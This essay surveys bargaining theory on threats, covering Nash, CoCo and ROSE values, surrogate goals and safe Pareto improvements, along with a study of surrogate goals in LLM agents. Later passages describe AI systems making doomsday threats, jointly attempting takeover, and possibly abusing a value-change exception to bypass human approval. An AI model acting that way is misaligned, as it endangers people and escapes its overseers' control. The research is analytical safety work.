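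Alice may be able to threaten Bob too. Suppose she could bring a lawsuit that would cost her 2 and Bob 5. If both commit to their threats, the fallback is (2, −6) and the agreement is (9, 1). Alice has won back 1.5 of the 2.5 she had lost, but her threat also doubles their combined loss if bargaining breaks down, from 7 to 14.

Each side's best threat depends on the other's, but the payoffs are still determined, as Abreu and Pearce (2007) explain in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*. Every final agreement is Pareto-optimal, so if one party gains by changing its threat, the other loses. Nash showed that this contest always has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria lead to the same payoffs.

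Threats also work when no money can change hands. In the robot example, Nash's solution gives Alice two thirds of the time. Suppose Bob could wreck her garden without harming himself, and that this would be as bad for her as losing a full-time robot. Her fallback drops from 0 to −1, and her share of the robot's time to one third. If he could do twice as much damage, she would get no time. A threat can help Bob even if carrying it out would harm him too. Alice's weight at the original agreement is 1.5 and Bob's is 1.73, so threatening her with a harm of 1 gets him more time if the harm to him would be less than 1.5/1.73, or about 0.87.

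### The CoCo value

Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, gave a simple formula for games in which the parties can pay each other. They split any pair of payoffs, a for Alice and b for Bob, into two parts:

(a, b) = ((a+b)/2, (a+b)/2) + ((a−b)/2, (b−a)/2).

In the first part, both parties get the same amount, so they want the same thing. In the second, one party's gain is the other's loss. The cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value adds the best possible result of the first part to the result of the second when both parties play as well as they can.

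| Bob's choice | Payoffs (Alice, Bob) | Cooperative part | Competitive part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Alice alone | 10, 0 | 5, 5 | 5, −5 |
| Harass her | 4, −1 | 1.5, 1.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |

The best cooperative result gives Alice and Bob 5 each. In the competitive part, Bob does better by harassing Alice, which gives (2.5, −2.5). Adding the two parts gives (7.5, 2.5), the same result as in Nash's theory.

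Nash, Harsanyi, Raiffa and Selten proposed different solutions for games with threats, and Kalai and Kalai showed that these all give the same result when the parties can pay each other. Payments make the Pareto frontier a straight line on which one party gains a dollar whenever the other loses one, so the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions divide the gain from agreement equally. The formula is also practical for large games, since *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) notes that computers can solve both parts efficiently.

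The same formula applies to ordinary competition. The working-paper version, *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), describes two hot-dog sellers who can each go to an airport with 40 customers or a beach with 100. The first seller makes $1 per hot dog and the second makes $2. If they choose the same place, they split the customers.

The two sellers together earn the most, $240, if the first goes to the airport and the second to the beach. In the competitive part, both go to the beach, where the second earns $50 more than the first. The CoCo value gives each seller half of the $240, then shifts half of the $50 difference from the first to the second, so the first gets 120 − 25 = $95 and the second gets 120 + 25 = $145. The first seller earns $40 of that at the airport, and the second pays the first the other $55 for staying away from the beach.

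### Why the ability to hurt pays

Under the CoCo formula, a party gains as much by lowering the other side's fallback by a dollar as by raising its own by a dollar. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* (Diffractor, 2022), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, points out that if someone acquires an option that they don't care about but that the other side would pay $1,000 to avoid, the CoCo value awards them $500 for not using it. If a shared robot divided its time or earnings by this rule, both owners would have a reason to look for new ways of hurting each other.

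The CoCo value takes the cost of a threat into account. Kalai and Kalai consider two players who each get 2 if the first behaves well. The first can instead punish the second, who then gets 0. If punishing costs the first player nothing, the CoCo value is (3, 1). If it costs the first player far more than the second loses, the value is (2, 2). A rival rule, which depends only on how much each player can guarantee themselves, gives (3, 1) in both cases.

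To find a rule that doesn't pay for threats, we need to know which of the CoCo value's axioms to give up. For games without private information, Kalai and Kalai prove that it is the only value with these properties:

- Pareto efficiency: the parties get the largest possible total.
- Shift invariance: adding a constant to someone's payoffs adds the same constant to their result.
- Payoff dominance: a party that comes out ahead in every outcome doesn't end up behind.
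- Invariance to redundant strategies: adding an action that only duplicates a mixture of existing ones changes nothing.
- Monotonicity in actions: having more actions to choose from never makes a party worse off.

The harassment example shows how these axioms force Alice to give Bob part of the total. Suppose first that Bob can't help harassing her, but Alice has a button that stops him and leaves her with 7.5 and him with 2.5. Bob ends up 5 behind her whether or not she presses it. By payoff dominance and shift invariance, the solution can't put him further behind than that. Since the total is 10, he must get at least 2.5.

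Now suppose Bob also has the option of leaving Alice alone. By monotonicity, the extra option can't hurt him. Removing Alice's button can't help her, and the total is still 10, so it can't hurt Bob either. These two changes give us the original game, so Bob must still get at least 2.5 there. The same argument from Alice's side shows that she must get at least 7.5.

Diffractor rejects the step in which Bob gains the option of leaving Alice alone. Alice might reasonably pay to stop someone who had no choice about harassing her, but it doesn't follow that she should pay someone who could choose to stop. Having more options can also be a disadvantage. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because a sensible opponent will swerve. If that driver gets a steering wheel, the opponent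 can start demanding that she swerve some of the time.

Kalai and Kalai defend monotonicity with an example in which two neighbours share a lawn. If one of them waters it, that person gets 1 and the other gets 5. If neither does, or both do, they get nothing. An arbitrator would have one of them water the lawn and the other pay 2, so that each ends up with 3. If the second neighbour's sprinkler broke and the arbitrator then let the first water the lawn without compensation, the second would get 5 instead of 3. Each neighbour would therefore want to break their own sprinkler before the other did.

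Monotonicity gives parties a reason to acquire weapons, but without it, they may have a reason to throw away useful tools. I think weapons are the greater danger only where the parties can't easily police them but an arbitrator can check whether someone deliberately broke a useful tool, such as a sprinkler.

### Why Alice has to believe the threat

If Alice refuses to pay, harassing her costs Bob 1 and no longer gets him anything. If she expects him to give up then, the fallback is (10, 0) and his threat is worthless. The same reasoning ruled out empty threats in Rubinstein's alternating-offers model. Nash avoided the problem by assuming that both sides can bind themselves to their threats, which is often unrealistic. Kalai and Kalai note that when countries bargain over trade, aid and military action, it may be hard to find an arbitrator who can make them honour their commitments.

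Threats are easier to believe when the parties deal with each other repeatedly. In Abreu and Pearce's 2007 model, two parties play the same game round after round until they sign a binding contract. In each round, they choose a demand and an action, and the actions affect both parties while they negotiate. Each party has a small chance of being a stubborn type that follows a fixed plan, such as never settling for less than a certain amount.

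Almost any efficient division can be an equilibrium when there are no stubborn types, but when there are some, a rational party can pretend to be one. Abreu and Pearce prove that as the chance of real stubbornness approaches zero, each party can secure almost exactly what it would get in Nash's theory. To do so, it demands that amount and carries out Nash's recommended threat in every round until the other side gives in.

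Suppose Alice's business earns 10 a month, and Bob harasses her while demanding 2.5 a month. Until they agree, she gets 4 a month and he gets −1. Giving in would leave her with 7.5, so holding out costs her 3.5 a month. If she offers him 2, holding out costs him only 3. As long as he demands 2.5, any offer below that leaves Alice under more pressure than Bob. But if he demanded 3.5, holding out would cost her only 2.5, and with her offer still at 2, he would be under more pressure than she is. If they are equally patient, 2.5 is therefore the most he can demand without becoming the weaker side.

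In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) developed Nash's suggestion about how to choose among the equilibria of his game, and applied similar reasoning to repeated games with contracts. They consider enforcing threats much less of a problem in these repeated games than in Nash's one-off game. Alice doesn't have to guess what Bob would do after a breakdown, because she can see what he is doing now.

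The contracts also matter because, if Bob couldn't bind himself to stop, Alice might pay him this month and face the same demand the next. Abreu and Pearce point out that without such contracts, a small chance of stubbornness generally isn't enough to single out one division.

### A fallback that both sides would stick to

Diffractor first proposed ignoring any fallback that a party would regret if talks failed. Each side's plan must be its best response to the other's, and the parties then split the gain from agreement equally. Bob would rather not harass Alice if she won't pay, so the fallback is (10, 0) and he gets nothing.

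The parties may also coordinate their fallback plans through a shared random signal, much as drivers use a traffic light. If neither can gain by ignoring the signal, the result is a correlated equilibrium. Computers can find such equilibria efficiently, but there are usually many of them. In Chicken, one has Alice swerve and another has Bob swerve, so the parties may end up bargaining over the fallback instead. It is also unclear how to extend the idea to three or more parties, since what a group can get depends on whether the others work together.

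Another problem is that small changes in preferences can have large effects. Suppose Bob comes to enjoy harassing Alice very slightly, so that his payoff from it is 0.01 instead of -1. He would now do it even if she never paid, so the fallback becomes (4, 0.01), and an equal split of the gain gives him about 3. One reader of Diffractor's post raised the related objection that agents would have an extra incentive to change their preferences before bargaining.

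### The ROSE value

Diffractor then proposed the ROSE value, which stands for "random-order surplus extraction". With two parties who can pay each other, it works as follows:

1. One party goes first and commits to an action. The other would respond by doing whatever is best for itself. The first party pays it just enough to choose the response with the largest total instead, and keeps the rest. The first party picks the action that leaves it with the most.
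2. The second party then proposes the best joint outcome overall. It guarantees the first party the amount from step 1 and keeps everything else.
3. The parties repeat the calculation with the order reversed, and each gets the average of its two results.

In the hot-dog example, if the first seller commits to the beach, the second would go there too and earn $100. The second would earn only $80 at the airport, so the first pays the second $20 to go there and keeps $80 of the $100 earned alone at the beach. The best joint outcome totals $240, which leaves $160 for the second seller.

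If the second seller commits to the beach before the first chooses a location, the first can earn $50 there or $40 at the airport. The second therefore pays the first $10 to go to the airport, which leaves the second with $190 and the first with $50. Averaging over the two orders of commitment gives the first seller $65 and the second $175, compared with $95 and $145 under the CoCo value. The first seller gets less because the payment for staying away from the beach covers only what that seller gives up, no matter how much the second seller would lose from competition.

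In the harassment example, Bob gets nothing in either order. If he goes first and leaves Alice alone, she has all 10. If he commits to harassing her, the total is 3 and she would have 4 without any payment, so he would get −1. If Alice goes first, she doesn't need to pay him because he would leave her alone anyway. The ROSE value is (10, 0). If he gained 0.01 from harassing her, he would get 0.01, not 3.

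Diffractor proves that the ROSE value resists one kind of threat. It stays the same if we give every party buttons that destroy fixed amounts of the others' utility, which they can press alongside any other action without losing any utility themselves. A button that destroys 6 of Alice's utility lowers the total by 6, but it also lowers what she could get alone by 6, so Bob can't extract any more than before.

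The value is also Pareto-optimal, and nobody gets less than they could guarantee themselves alone. However, it is monotonic in actions only for the party that goes first. When only Bob can act and Alice can only pay him, Diffractor shows that this value is the only solution that satisfies a short list of axioms, including resistance to threats. No equally satisfying proof exists for games in which both sides act.

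With more than two parties, Diffractor first tried Shapley values, but they failed in an example with a bomb in a shared house. The bomb gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't, so the housemates must give it at least 1 to stop it from exploding. Whichever team the bomb joins has to provide that 1, so the bomb's Shapley value, the average value it adds to a team, is below 0, and it does better by exploding. Diffractor instead has the parties move in a random order and averages over all possible orders.

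When the parties can't pay each other, Diffractor puts weights on their utilities and treats the weighted utilities as an imaginary currency. An agreement is a solution if doing the calculation in its matching currency produces the same agreement. Alice gets the robot five ninths of the time, or about 56 per cent. Bob's threat to wreck her garden doesn't change this share, although it would halve her share under Nash's solution. A useful alternative would still help her, though. If she could borrow a neighbour's robot 40 per cent of the time, her share would rise to about 73 per cent, because Bob could no longer credibly demand most of the shared robot for himself.

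### Several solutions and conditional threats

The robot example has only one such solution, but other problems have several. Suppose Alice and Bob can choose a plan worth 0.9 to her and 0.6 to him, or one worth 0.6 to her and 0.9 to him. They can also give one person total control, which is worth 1 to that person and 0 to the other, or hold a lottery between any of these options. Both compromise plans are ROSE solutions, and so is a coin toss between them. All three are better for both parties than a coin toss for total control, but Alice and Bob still disagree about which to pick.

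Diffractor's best guess is to bargain again over which solution to use, with the worst of them as a guarantee, and to repeat this until the remaining disagreement is tiny. There is no proof that the process works. A reader objected that one obstinate party could still threaten to block everything over the last tiny amount. Diffractor replied that nobody can prevent this, but the other party can make sure that the obstinate one doesn't gain from it.

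A more serious weakness is that the proof covers only buttons that do the same damage whatever the target does. Bob's harassment isn't covered if he would stop when Alice pays. Suppose she can hand him her 10, and he can commit to harassing her only if she doesn't. If he goes first, she would rather keep her money and be harassed, which leaves her with 4. He can therefore pay her 4 to hand over the 10, and keep 6. When Alice goes first, he still gets nothing. His average is 3, more than the 2.5 he gets under the CoCo value.

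The ROSE value limits how much a party can gain by threatening more damage. If Bob could do 1,000 worth of damage, he would get all 10 when he goes first and nothing when Alice does, so his average would be 5. If Alice could not hand over her earnings, the CoCo value would have her pay him 499.5. Diffractor concludes that conditional threats still benefit the threatener, but in proportion to what the threatener can get out of them rather than the damage they would do.

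In a later comment, Diffractor reported that a first attempt to fix this had failed, but that a second candidate provably withstands conditional threats. Diffractor gave neither a definition nor a proof in the comment, and said that much work remains.

### The baker's bread

Another reader asked how an honest baker could make a living under the ROSE value. Bob has baked a loaf that is worth 4 to Alice and nothing to him. He can give it to her or throw it away. Under the ROSE value, Alice only has to pay him a cent, since he gains nothing by throwing it away. The CoCo value would give him 2.

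Bob could ask for payment before baking. If the ingredients cost $1, Alice would have to promise him $1.01. If she wants bread only half the time, she would have to promise $2.02 on the days she wants it. That covers his costs but leaves him almost no profit.

The result depends on how we describe the trade. Suppose instead that each side can commit to a price, and the loaf is sold only if they name the same one. If Alice goes first, she names a price of 0 and keeps the full value of 4. If Bob goes first, he names 4. The ROSE value is now 2 each. Bob's loaf and preferences are the same, but he can now commit to not selling below his price.

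### Threats and ordinary refusals

That commitment looks a lot like a threat. Bob says that unless Alice pays him, he will throw away bread she could have eaten. Most people would still say that a baker may refuse to give away his bread, but that Bob may not demand money for leaving Alice's customers alone.

One test of whether a plan is a threat is to ask what the party would do if no payment were possible. Bob wouldn't harass Alice, because it would leave him worse off by 1, so his plan to harass her is a threat. But if he dislikes waste, he would rather give her the unsold loaf than throw it away, so refusing to give it to her would also count as a threat.

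Another test is whether the target would be better off if the other party didn't exist. Alice would have her 10 without Bob the harasser, but she would have no bread without Bob the baker. This test fits our intuitions better, and it also explains a remark by Kalai and Kalai about their lawn example. Suppose the first neighbour owns the lawn and the second only enjoys looking at it. Watering it is still worth 1 to the first and 5 to the second, so the CoCo value still requires the second to pay 2. Kalai and Kalai accept that it may seem unfair for an owner to charge a neighbour for watering her own lawn.

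This owner's refusal to water the lawn is a threat by the first test, because she would water it even if nobody could pay her, but not by the second, because her neighbour would have no lawn to look at without her. The payoffs are the same whether the neighbours share the lawn or one of them owns it, so no rule based only on payoffs can treat the two cases differently.

It would also be unwise to ignore every conditional threat. A reader of Diffractor's work gave the example of a thief who could break into a house to steal gold and an owner who could defend it. The owner's plan to fight back is also a conditional threat, because it makes stealing worse for the thief and changes nothing if the thief stays away. A bargaining rule that ignored this threat would favour the thief.

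The robot raises the same difficulty. If Alice and Bob can't agree, it stands idle, and Bob can use this to demand a larger share. If Alice would have had the robot to herself without him, his veto looks like a threat. But if she needed his half of the money to buy it, he is only refusing to give away what he paid for.

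## Can an agent be protected against threats?

Bargaining can fail badly even between highly capable agents. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) describes two AI systems that want the same resource. Each can lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of it, but neither can verify the other's commitment straight away. Both lock in the demand, and each learns of the other's commitment too late to change its own. The demands add up to 120 per cent, so no deal is possible.

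This can happen even if neither side is stupid. Suppose Alice thinks there is a probability q that Bob has locked in a demand for 60 per cent. If he hasn't, he will accept 40 per cent if she locks in 60, or split evenly if she stays flexible. Locking in 60 per cent gives her an expected 60(1−q), since she gets nothing if both lock in. Staying flexible gives her 40q + 50(1−q). Locking in is better if q is below 20 per cent, so if each thinks the other is that unlikely to lock in, both will.

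Alice could try to avoid this by committing to 60 per cent unless Bob has made an incompatible commitment. But if Bob knows that she will back down, he can safely lock in 60 per cent, or even 90. Alice can foresee this, so she has a reason to drop the exception, and Bob has the same reason to drop his.

### Refusing unfair demands

Alice could instead be known as someone who never gives in to threats. If Bob is certain that she won't pay, he has no reason to threaten her, since harassing her customers would cost him $1,000 and gain him nothing.

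However, Bob can also commit to harassing anyone who doesn't pay, including people who never pay, in the hope that they will notice and make an exception for him. Each side wants the other to adapt to its fixed policy, and it isn't obvious why the target should succeed. If both policies are fixed, Alice loses $6,000 and Bob loses $1,000.

A less drastic policy, developed from an idea of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is to accept unfair demands only some of the time. Suppose Alice thinks an even split is fair and Bob demands 60 per cent. If she accepts with a probability just under 5/6, he gets slightly less than 50 per cent on average (60 × 5/6 = 50), so he would have done better to ask for half. If he demands 90 per cent, she accepts with a probability just under 5/9. Alice doesn't need to know whether Bob can still change his mind, because her answer depends only on what he demands.

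Always refusing would discourage Bob just as well, but Alice would get nothing whenever he made an unfair demand anyway. Accepting five times out of six gives her about 33 per cent on average.

The same method works for the harassment. Bob demands $2,500, and Alice thinks he deserves nothing. If she pays with probability p, his expected gain is 2,500p − 1,000(1−p), which is negative as long as p is below 2/7. If she pays with a probability just under 2/7 and Bob threatens her anyway, she expects to keep about $5,000, compared with $4,000 if she never pays. If harassing her cost him $10,000 instead of $1,000, she could pay almost 80 per cent of the time and the threat would still be unprofitable. She needs to know roughly what Bob stands to gain and lose, and he has to believe that she will refuse as often as she says.

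The policy becomes wasteful when people honestly disagree about what is fair. Suppose Alice asks for two thirds of the robot's time, her share under Nash's solution, but Bob prefers the ROSE value, which gives her five ninths. To stop her from gaining by a demand he considers unfair, he has to refuse it one time in six, leaving the robot idle. If each side thinks it deserves 60 per cent, each will reject the other's demand a third of the time. At 80 per cent, the rejection rate rises to three quarters.

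Bob could adjust his idea of fairness after a few failed negotiations, but Alice could then move it in her favour by being stubborn. Keeping it fixed avoids this, and is tolerable if a failed negotiation only leaves a robot idle. If failure meant a war, even a small chance of refusal could be too much.

### A decoy for threats

Another approach leaves the demands unchanged and makes failure less harmful. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), Baumann suggested that an agent add a meaningless goal to its utility function so that threats target this goal instead of what it originally cared about. Caspar Oesterheld had proposed the idea in unpublished work a year earlier, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

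Suppose Alice has an AI agent negotiate for her. She makes it care exactly as much about Bob burning $1,000 of his own money as about him spending $1,000 on harassing her customers. Bob can now threaten to burn the money instead, which would cost him the same and is just as likely to work. If the agent gives in, Alice still pays $2,500, but if it refuses, Bob burns his money and she keeps all $10,000.

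If negotiations fail one time in ten, Alice's expected income rises from $7,150 to $7,750, while Bob's stays at $2,150. She doesn't have to estimate what he deserves or how likely he is to threaten her, as she would if she offered him a fixed sum to leave her alone.

Bob is indifferent between the two threats so far, so he might harass Alice's customers anyway. DiGiovanni suggests making the agent slightly more sensitive to the surrogate threat. For example, burning $1,000 could be as persuasive as harassment that would cost Bob $1,001. If Bob isn't sure that the agent takes the surrogate goal seriously, Alice may have to offer him a bigger advantage.

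*Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models the negotiation with Nash's bargaining solution and finds that making the surrogate threat more attractive to the threatener worsens the target's bargaining position. Alice pays half the difference between what the threat would cost her and what it would cost Bob, so if he could get the same effect by burning only $500, she would pay $2,750 instead of $2,500. The surrogate would then benefit her only if negotiations failed more than 4 per cent of the time.

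Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each threat is. If Alice's decoy is too unattractive, Bob will ignore it, but if it is too attractive, she will give up more than before.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised this idea in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement is a rule that replaces the agents' bargaining strategies with new ones. It must leave every agent at least as well off as the original strategies would have, for every combination of original strategies in some specified set.

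*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. Alice and Bob each choose whether to insist or yield, and they fight if both insist. Bob can also surrender completely, which is worth 8 to Alice and 0 to him. He would never choose this on his own because yielding is always better for him.

The two agents can't easily agree on a fixed deal. If each thinks it will insist while the other yields, each expects to get 5, and no outcome is worth a total of 10. But they can agree to write "insist" or "yield" on a piece of paper, reveal their choices at the same time, and then do what the table specifies.

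| What Alice and Bob write | Old payoffs | New payoffs | What they then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insist, insist | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Fight with probability 5/12, otherwise both yield |
| Insist, yield | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Bob surrenders and Alice pays him 3 |
| Yield, insist | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Bob surrenders and Alice pays him 5 |
| Yield, yield | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Bob surrenders and Alice pays him 4 |

Every old payoff v has become 0.5v + 2.5. This only changes the zero point and unit of each person's utility function, so the strategic problem is the same as before. In both games, Alice should insist if she thinks the chance that Bob will insist is below one sixth. If they both make the choices they would have made originally, neither can end up worse off.

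This is also why the new game doesn't shift bargaining power. Suppose the agreement had only made fights less harmful, changing −9 to −2 and leaving the other payoffs alone. Alice would insist as long as the chance of Bob insisting was below 40 per cent, so there would probably be more fights. The new game avoids this by also making yielding more attractive.

The argument assumes that people never choose an option that is worse for them whatever the others do, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the zero points and units of the payoffs. The second assumption is closely related to scale invariance, the axiom that did worst in bargaining experiments. For example, people who care about equal payoffs might yield more readily when the result is 5 and 3 than when it is 5 and 1. That makes the guarantee doubtful for humans, but an AI agent could be designed to satisfy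 the assumption.

The parties also need to keep their promises. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's original scheme, people instruct representatives to pursue modified goals, and each side has to verify that the other's representative has those goals. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, argue that promises like those in the table are easier to enforce, since anyone can check afterwards whether Alice and Bob did what they agreed. Courts or a concern for reputation may therefore be enough to enforce them, and people can play the new game without a representative.

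Even without payments from Alice to Bob, an outsider can sometimes make an improvement possible. Suppose Bob can't surrender, so that every outcome except a fight is worth a total of 6. Alice and Bob promise that if both write "insist", they will pay a total of 24 to whoever holds a security, instead of fighting. Each still ends up with −9, so they have as much reason as before to avoid a clash. But the 24 now goes to the holder instead of being destroyed, so a buyer should be willing to pay for the security in advance.

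If the buyer thinks Alice and Bob will each insist with probability one sixth, the security is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. They can split this money and gain about 0.33 each, whatever happens next. The buyer must not be able to provoke a clash, and Alice and Bob must not learn the price before they play, since they could infer from it how likely the buyer thinks a clash is.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that such a scheme can work in nearly any game in which the parties' interests aren't completely opposed, as long as some buyer thinks the security might pay out. They also tested schemes without outside buyers on random two-player games, generating 50,000 for each size from three to nine options per player. Payments between the players made safe improvements much more common and valuable than earlier methods did. But random games may not resemble real disputes, and the test assumed that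 players could transfer utility without loss or limit.

### Renegotiating after a clash

An improvement in the rules helps only if both sides adopt it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) ask when each side would do so out of self-interest. In their model, each party submits a computer program that bargains for it and can read the other's code. A renegotiation program makes its usual demands and, if these lead to a conflict, proposes a less harmful outcome. It accepts that outcome only if the other program proposes it too. If the other program isn't a renegotiation program, the renegotiation program keeps to its original strategy.

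In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two AI systems are bargaining over a successor's values. One demands 50 per cent influence. The other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. With renegotiation programs, they would still make the same demands and fail to agree, but each would then propose that they both try to take over without using doomsday devices. They could also agree to simulate a war and honour the result.

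The demands have to stay the same, or the prospect of a milder conflict could make the parties bargain harder. The fallback also can't give Bob more than he would get by giving Alice everything she wanted, or he might prefer the clash. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore have each party accept at least those fallbacks that give the other no more than it would get by conceding completely. They prove that, under certain assumptions, each party prefers to do this, and neither ends up with less than its worst payoff from any Pareto-optimal outcome.

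The value of this guarantee depends on how bad the conflict would be. If Alice and Bob would otherwise fight a war that was worse for both than surrender, the guarantee would rule out the war. But if they are dividing the robot's time, the worst Pareto-optimal outcome for Alice is that Bob gets all of it, which gives her a utility of 0, the same as if the robot stands idle. The guarantee therefore doesn't rule out leaving the robot idle.

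Because more than one fallback is acceptable, each program proposes a set of outcomes, and the programs choose an efficient one that appears in both sets, so Alice and Bob don't have to guess the same compromise in advance.

The result requires that each party can verify what the other's program would have done in other circumstances. It also assumes that the parties choose their programs independently, although DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that this may not be necessary. It further assumes that neither party expects its own willingness to renegotiate to make the other bargain harder.

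The last assumption is the most doubtful. If Alice offers a fallback only to opponents who don't exploit her willingness to renegotiate, Bob would lose that fallback by bargaining harder. But DiGiovanni concedes that the published program makes its offer unconditionally, so Bob has little to lose. A conditional offer might fix this, but DiGiovanni says that the researchers still need to confirm that it works formally. Bob might also assume that agents who renegotiate are soft and demand more from all of them, without examining Alice's program in detail.

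### Choosing an improvement

Agents may agree to adopt a safe improvement but disagree about which one. In the Chicken example, Alice and Bob could use payments to raise all of Alice's payoffs by 2 and leave Bob's unchanged, or they could do the reverse. If they insist on different versions, they have to bargain over which to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made this second bargaining problem harder in their random games, because payments let one side take the other's gains.

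The second problem may still be less dangerous than the first. If the original conflict was a devastating war, each side might happily accept the other's favourite way of avoiding it. But if they can't agree in time, they will have to play the original game, with the same risks as before.

Oesterheld has also identified what he calls a gap in the theoretical justification. A safe improvement is better than some default, but not necessarily better than every alternative. Suppose Alice would normally tell her AI agent to protect her income and let it decide when to pay. Adding a surrogate goal improves on those instructions, but it doesn't follow that she should add one, because she might do even better by telling the agent never to pay.

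Renegotiation is meant to close this gap by improving on whatever strategy an agent would otherwise use. If Alice prefers a program that never pays, she can turn it into a renegotiation program that makes the same refusals but could make a failed negotiation less harmful. This answers the objection only to the extent that the assumptions about verification and punishment are true.

### Cheap conflict and higher demands

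The most serious practical objection may be that people who expect to lose little from conflict will take more risks. Economists call this moral hazard, as when a driver takes less care because the car is insured. Once Alice knows that she will lose nothing if a negotiation fails, she might train her AI agent to be more stubborn. Bob would then lose money more often and collect less, so he would have no reason to threaten the surrogate goal.

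DiGiovanni distinguishes two promises an agent could make to prevent this. Under participation independence, Alice demands the same amount whether or not Bob takes part in the safe improvement. Under foreknowledge independence, she demands what she would have demanded if she had known from the start that he wouldn't take part.

She could keep the first promise and break the second. Suppose she fixes her demand at 60 per cent for everyone because she expects Bob to take part. If she had known that he wouldn't, she would have demanded only 50. Bob gains nothing by staying out, since she will demand 60 per cent either way. But her expectation has already raised her demand, which makes a real conflict more likely if he stays out.

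It is still unclear which promise Bob should require. Participation independence is enough in the model of DiGiovanni and colleagues, but some researchers think foreknowledge independence matters too. I think they are right to worry about long preparations. If Alice spends twenty years training AI systems and choosing what to fight over, knowing that a surrogate goal will eventually protect her, Bob can hardly work out what she would have done without that knowledge.

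It can help for the agent to adopt the surrogate goal before it sets its demands, because it will then care about the threats those demands provoke. If Alice instead sets the demands first, knowing that only the surrogate goal is at risk, she has little reason to be moderate. DiGiovanni therefore wants developers to avoid early commitments that would rule out safe improvements later.

One such commitment could be a strict rule that an AI may never change its values without human approval. If a war had killed everyone who could approve, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult humans. An AI that wanted to change its values for other reasons could abuse this exception by calling the new ones a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni thinks the added risk would be minimal, but that depends on whether anyone could check the AI's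 claim.

### Surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI language models can treat a decoy as seriously as a real threat. They wrote 101 scenarios, mostly with GPT-4's help, and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its business directory. In the decoy version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead.

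The researchers first measured how often each model gave in to the ordinary threat, using 20 responses per scenario. They then tried to make it give in to the surrogate threat equally often. They compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught the model to respond to surrogate threats as it had responded to ordinary ones.
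- A three-step procedure asked the model whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a response to the rewritten version.
- A variant of the three-step procedure used a model that the researchers had fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The three steps take place in separate conversations. The model that decides whether to give in sees only an ordinary threat. It doesn't know that nobody will get hurt, so that knowledge can't make it more stubborn. This removes one source of moral hazard, but an owner can still make the model more stubborn in general.

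Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, and the three-step procedure did almost as well. The simple prompt did much worse and also changed how models responded to ordinary threats, which the other methods barely affected.

A surrogate goal should not change an agent's behavior when nobody is making a threat. Alice wouldn't want her agent to spend her money campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which a model could prevent money from burning outside a threat. Some were deliberately tricky, such as one in which a bush fire "threatens" a house full of cash.

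| Method | Approximate change in behaviour without a threat |
|---|---|
| Three-step procedure | 1 to 5 percentage points at most, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Just over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | Over 10 points |

The three-step procedure and fine-tuning had little or no effect on scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus much worse on some of these tests, apparently because the model refused to answer more questions, but it didn't hurt GPT-4. The three-step procedure had the best balance of accuracy and side effects. One exception was GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that the researchers got results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

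These models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are several generations old, and the researchers did the fine-tuning in April 2024. Newer models may follow a simple prompt better, or they may be more inclined to refuse all threats. Some of the old models already seemed to refuse all threats in early trials, which would have made the test trivial, so the researchers changed the instructions to get more varied behaviour. The rates at which models gave in therefore don't show how often they would give in without those changes.

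The experiment also tested only the target's side. No threatener had to decide whether to believe that the surrogate goal was real or to switch to the harmless threat. And the target could only give in or refuse, so it was obvious what it meant to treat the two threats alike. This is less clear when the target has other options. A real restaurant owner could answer the rumours with an advertising campaign, but he has no equivalent response to a company that burns its own money.

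## What does a party gain by misreporting its values?

Nash's solution gives Bob a third of the robot's time because his utility is √(1−x), but the robot relies on him to report it. If he reports 1−x instead, he gets half. His true utility rises from 0.58 to 0.71, while Alice's falls from 0.67 to 0.5.

Bob's lie hides his dislike of risk. At an even split, another percentage point of the robot's time raises Alice's true utility by 2 per cent but Bob's by only 1 per cent, so Bob would lose time to her if he reported honestly. More generally, Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that when two parties divide something without risk, making one of them more risk-averse never hurts the other under the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

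### The best lie about one good

*Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) considers two parties who divide a single good and can claim to dislike risk or not to mind it, but not to enjoy it. Claiming not to mind risk is then a dominant strategy, the best report whatever the other side reports.

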